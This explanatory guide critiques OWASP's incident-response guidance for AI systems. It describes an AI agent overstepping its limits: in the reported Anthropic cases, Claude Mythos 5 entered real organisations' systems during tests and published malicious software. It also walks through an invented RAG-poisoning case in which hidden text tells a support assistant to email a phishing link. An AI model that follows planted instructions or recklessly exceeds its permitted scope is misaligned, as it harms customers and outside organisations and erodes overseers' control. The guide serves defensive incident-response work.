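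The first severity score is therefore based on partial information. The supplier case might score a 2 when an employee reports one strange answer and a 4 once the team finds the payments. Teams should score an incident quickly so that they can act, then rescore it as they learn more.

### Can a team meet the response times?

OWASP ties response times to severity and gives example targets for a critical incident:

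| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Initial containment | Under 15 minutes |
| Eradication | Under 4 hours |
| Restored service | Under 8 hours |
| Telling executives | Immediately |

OWASP defines the containment target as the time allowed to *begin* limiting the spread, so it is less strict than it looks. Revoking a key or switching off an assistant takes a few minutes if the person on call has permission to do it. At night, a small firm would need its outside monitoring service to have that permission. OWASP doesn't specify whether the time runs from when the problem begins, when somebody notices it or when the team declares an incident. The difference matters a great deal when the limit is 15 minutes, so a company should write the starting point into its plan.

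Whether the other targets are realistic depends on the repair. If the company has an earlier version of the model that it knows is clean, it can probably restore and test it the same day. Deleting a planted document may be even quicker. A company that rents its model has to wait for the provider to fix a fault, so it can restore service within eight hours only if it has another provider or a manual process ready.

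Retraining cannot be done in four hours, because training a large model can take weeks and the team must first find the data that caused the problem. The company might still have a safe older model running by the evening, so it should track restoring service and retraining separately, and keep the incident open when service returns.

The remediation score makes this worse. If a score of 4 means that repair will be long and difficult, an incident can be rated critical because nobody can fix it quickly, and that rating then requires a fix within four hours. Companies would do better to keep the 15-minute target for all critical incidents and set repair deadlines by the type of repair, with more time for retraining.

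### Who needs to know

Severity also determines who hears about an incident. For a critical incident, OWASP recommends quickly informing executives, the board, lawyers, regulators and the public, with updates as often as every hour. A high-severity incident might need daily updates, and news of a low-severity one can stay within a smaller internal group. The plan should specify who calls whom and when an email is enough. The team should record each notification. It should also have a channel outside the company's systems, such as Signal, in case the attacker is reading internal messages.

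The score works well for deciding whether to alert the chief executive immediately, but it is a poor guide to legal duties. The law may require a report for a medium incident that exposes a few customers' personal data, but not for a critical failure of an internal tool. Whatever the score, lawyers should check the reporting rules for every declared incident that involves personal data, customers or possible injury.

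California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's limit will be 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These deadlines don't bind most users of the guide, because the laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. IRMI gives this threshold for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that it is the same in both states. A company that only builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is much more likely to have duties under data protection law and its contracts with customers.

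## How is an incident contained, removed and recovered from?

OWASP's response steps depend on whether the attack is on a company's own AI system, its supply chain or an outside provider.

| | Own AI system | Supply chain | Outside provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Quarantine suspicious sessions, limit queries, restrict access to the model | Take the model offline if the business can manage without it; find every copy of a malicious package | Replace access keys; suspend or limit calls to the provider |
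| Remove the cause | Check model files and replace altered ones; clean the training data; replace keys | Compare the model and its code with signed originals; review shared libraries and datasets | Demand a root-cause analysis and repairs |
| Recover | Test the model's behaviour, attack it again, resume logging | Roll back, retrain or retire the model, or run it in isolation | Recheck answers from the period of the compromise; reassess the provider |

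A company that rents its model can't clean the model's training data or restore an earlier version. Replacing stolen keys locks out the thief but doesn't repair a poisoned model. OWASP lists one group of provider steps under "Isolation and Rollback", but none of them restores anything. The company can compare the model's answers to test questions with those from another provider's model, but it needs a report from its own provider to learn the cause. A contract can require that report, but OWASP leaves the contract review until after the incident, which is too late to add the requirement for that incident.

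A company that downloads an open model has more control because it holds the file. It can isolate the model or go back to an earlier version, but going back helps only if that version predates the tampering. The company usually lacks the original training data, and few companies could afford to retrain a large model from scratch.

OWASP places two steps too late. For attacks on a company's own system, it lists replacing keys under eradication, but a stolen key needs replacing at once. For supply-chain attacks, it lists preserving compromised files under post-incident activity, by which time the team may have overwritten them.

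### A false document in a support assistant

In this invented case, a retailer's support assistant runs on a rented model. It answers from a knowledge base that contains the company's manuals and articles imported nightly from its customer forum. It can also look up orders, send emails and issue small refunds. On Monday an attacker posts a fake article about refunds on the forum. The visible text falsely claims that customers must verify their card on an outside website. Hidden text instructs the assistant to email that website's address to anyone who asks for a refund. On Wednesday a customer complains.

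OWASP calls this attack RAG poisoning and describes it in the chapter on a company's own systems. The response steps in that chapter mostly cover sessions, model files and training data. They don't include removing a document from the store or suspending an agent's tools, so the retailer has to work out those steps itself.

Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. The person on call switches off the email and refund tools, stops the nightly import and excludes forum articles from the assistant's searches. The assistant can still answer from the manuals, so most customers keep their service.

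Before anyone deletes the article, the team preserves the original, including its hidden text, the time it was posted and the details of the account that posted it. The logs should already contain the prompts, retrieved documents and model version. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also recommend recording the instructions sent to tools and any human approvals. The retailer can't save a copy of the rented model, so the team should replay a few affected conversations in an isolated test copy of the assistant while the provider still runs the same version.

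A retrieval store usually splits each document into short passages and converts them into numbers for searching, so the team has to delete the article, its passages and any saved answers based on them. It also has to remove the forum post, or the next import will bring the article back. If the store didn't record where each passage came from, the team may have to rebuild the whole index.

To retest the assistant, the team should plant a harmless article, in new wording, that tells it to email a test address. Asking the old refund question again proves little, because the original article is gone. The team should repeat the test because the model's output varies. If the attack works one time in five, ten tests have an 11% chance of missing it (0.8<sup>10</sup>), and twenty have about a 1% chance.

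**Review.** The logs show that the assistant retrieved the article in 310 conversations and sent 42 emails. The retailer warns those 42 customers immediately, then checks the other 268 conversations for the false rule. Lawyers check whether the retailer must report a data breach. Afterwards, the team asks why a stranger's article could enter the same store as the manuals without approval. OWASP also recommends updating the inventory and response instructions, and sharing anonymised findings with groups such as MITRE.

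### Why deleting the document is not enough

Deleting the article removes the cause of this incident, but the assistant could still follow another hidden instruction. OWASP acknowledges that current AI systems can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from other input. Natanzi and Tang explain that applications give a model both commands and documents as ordinary language. Labels and warnings around untrusted text help, but they don't strictly separate it from commands.

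Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. In the retailer's case, the email tool could block any link to another website. The refund tool could check the order in the database and require an employee's approval. Ordinary software would enforce these rules, so an attacker couldn't remove them by rewording the article.

OWASP's eradication steps restrict access to the model and its files, but not what the model itself can access. OWASP mentions limiting an AI system's permissions in its example incidents, and repeating that advice here would have been more useful. It also suggests retraining a model on examples of attacks, which may make attacks succeed less often, but the retailer can't retrain a model it rents.

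Limiting what an AI system can do won't stop people from believing false information it gives them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant for electricity-grid operators. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources, causing it to recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. This can happen even if the assistant has no permission to operate equipment itself.

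Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators limit permissions, require human approval, keep a way to undo changes and verify where information comes from. The retailer needs that last control too, because its false refund rule could mislead customers even if the assistant had no tools. The retailer could let the assistant answer refund questions only from documents an employee has approved.

### Agent memory and backdoors

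Some agents save notes for later conversations. Suppose the retailer's assistant had noted on Tuesday that customers must verify their cards on the outside website. It could repeat this on Friday, even though the team deleted the article on Wednesday. To find such notes, the team needs to know when the agent wrote each one and which source it used.

OWASP mentions that attackers can exploit an agent's memory but gives no steps for cleaning it. The Coalition for Secure AI provides sample playbooks (written response procedures) for two memory attacks, MINJA and AgentPoison, and for Poison-RAG, an attack on retrieval systems. The coalition's general containment advice also includes disabling tools, which the retailer needed to do first. A team that runs agents with memory should start with these playbooks and use OWASP's guide for the wider investigation.

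A backdoor is harder to remove than a false note because it is part of what the model has learned. OWASP's list of resources for advanced teams includes three detectors:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that makes a model assign it to a different class.
- STRIP disturbs an input and watches the prediction. The prediction for a normal input becomes less certain, while one controlled by a trigger barely changes.
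- SentiNet looks for a small region of the input, such as a sticker in a photograph, that determines the class.

All three detectors look for changes in how a model classifies its input, and they were built mainly for images. A chatbot writes open-ended text, so a backdoor might make it produce insecure code without changing any classification. Neural Cleanse also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company renting a model doesn't have. With some adaptation, the detectors might suit a model that sorts support tickets, but they are a poor fit for one that writes the replies. OWASP doesn't warn readers about these limits and links only SentiNet to visual triggers, so a reader could assume that the other two are ready to use on a chatbot.

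OWASP also suggests trying likely triggers and comparing the model with a clean one. Teams can do both with language models, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers, too many to test. If a team has good reason to suspect a backdoor, replacing the model with one from a trusted source is safer than trying to prove it clean.

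### Incidents without an attacker

OWASP has no step-by-step procedure for failures like Air Canada's, which involve no attacker. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes malfunctions and losses from agents' automated transactions in its response system. If the retailer's assistant had invented the refund rule itself, there would be no article to delete and no attacker's account to close. The team could instead send refund questions to staff, make the assistant quote the approved policy, test it with questions worded in many ways and compensate customers who lost money.

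Agents can do more damage than this. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was installed on 15 real systems.

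In the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), containment was quick once the company knew where to look, but detection took months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest activity dated from April. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

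OWASP's procedures don't fit these cases well, because the company's own agent was the intruder. They cover informing customers, regulators and vendors, but not an unrelated organisation whose systems the agent has entered. A company that runs agents should also plan to notify that organisation, revoke any credentials the agent obtained and help undo the agent's changes.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of a simulation. By September, it had decided that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on that reasoning. It had rerun the models from points in the saved records with different evidence. Stronger evidence that the targets were real didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded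 that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had been reckless in pursuing it.

Other teams can use this method to test a model's own explanation if they have saved the full record and still have access to the same model. The findings come from Anthropic itself, which has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the repairs. The company moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to state in every prompt what the model may and may not access.

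Newer models behaved better but still need these limits. In Anthropic's simulation of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the real incidents.

### Evidence on comparable procedures

Two studies have tested response procedures comparable to those in the OWASP guide, but not the guide itself. Tuscano and Disso developed GenAI-IRF, a response framework for six recurring types of generative AI incident. They evaluated it with simulated scenarios and reviews by AI-security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies.

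They report agreement between raters of κ = 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If raters were choosing among six equally common types, a κ of 0.88 would mean they agreed about 90% of the time. The framework also scored 86.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. These are good results, but they measure only consistency and ease of use. The faster resolution times that Tuscano and Disso report are more relevant to a response team, although they come from simulations, where nobody has to deal with a slow provider or missing logs.

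*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into the agent itself. After the agent uses a tool, AIR checks the result against the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it directs the agent to contain the harm, repair what it can and end the task. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

They tested AIR on three agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

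| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 567 | 542 | All 122 in categories where repair was possible |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The other 445 code incidents belonged to categories that Xiao and colleagues treated as irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. Detecting such an action afterwards, even perfectly, is too late to undo it, which is another reason to limit what an agent can do.

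AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk categories in the test sets, so the results don't show how well AIR would handle unfamiliar kinds of incident. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection rates ranged from 85 to 96%.

AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions, which seems risky if an attacker controls it. In a related problem from the Claude cases, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A separate check that looks only at actions and their effects would be less prone to this error.

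*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) calls for "operationally validated" playbooks for the different organisations involved in an incident, including model providers and the companies that use their models. It ranks response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts contributed to the agenda. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the testing partner in the Claude cases, which sells security assessments. They disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations.

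Gekker and colleagues want exercises and empirical studies to test playbooks before organisations adopt them widely. The retailer could run a small exercise by planting a harmless false article in a test copy of its assistant. It could then time how long the team takes to switch off the tools and count how many affected conversations and copied passages the team finds.
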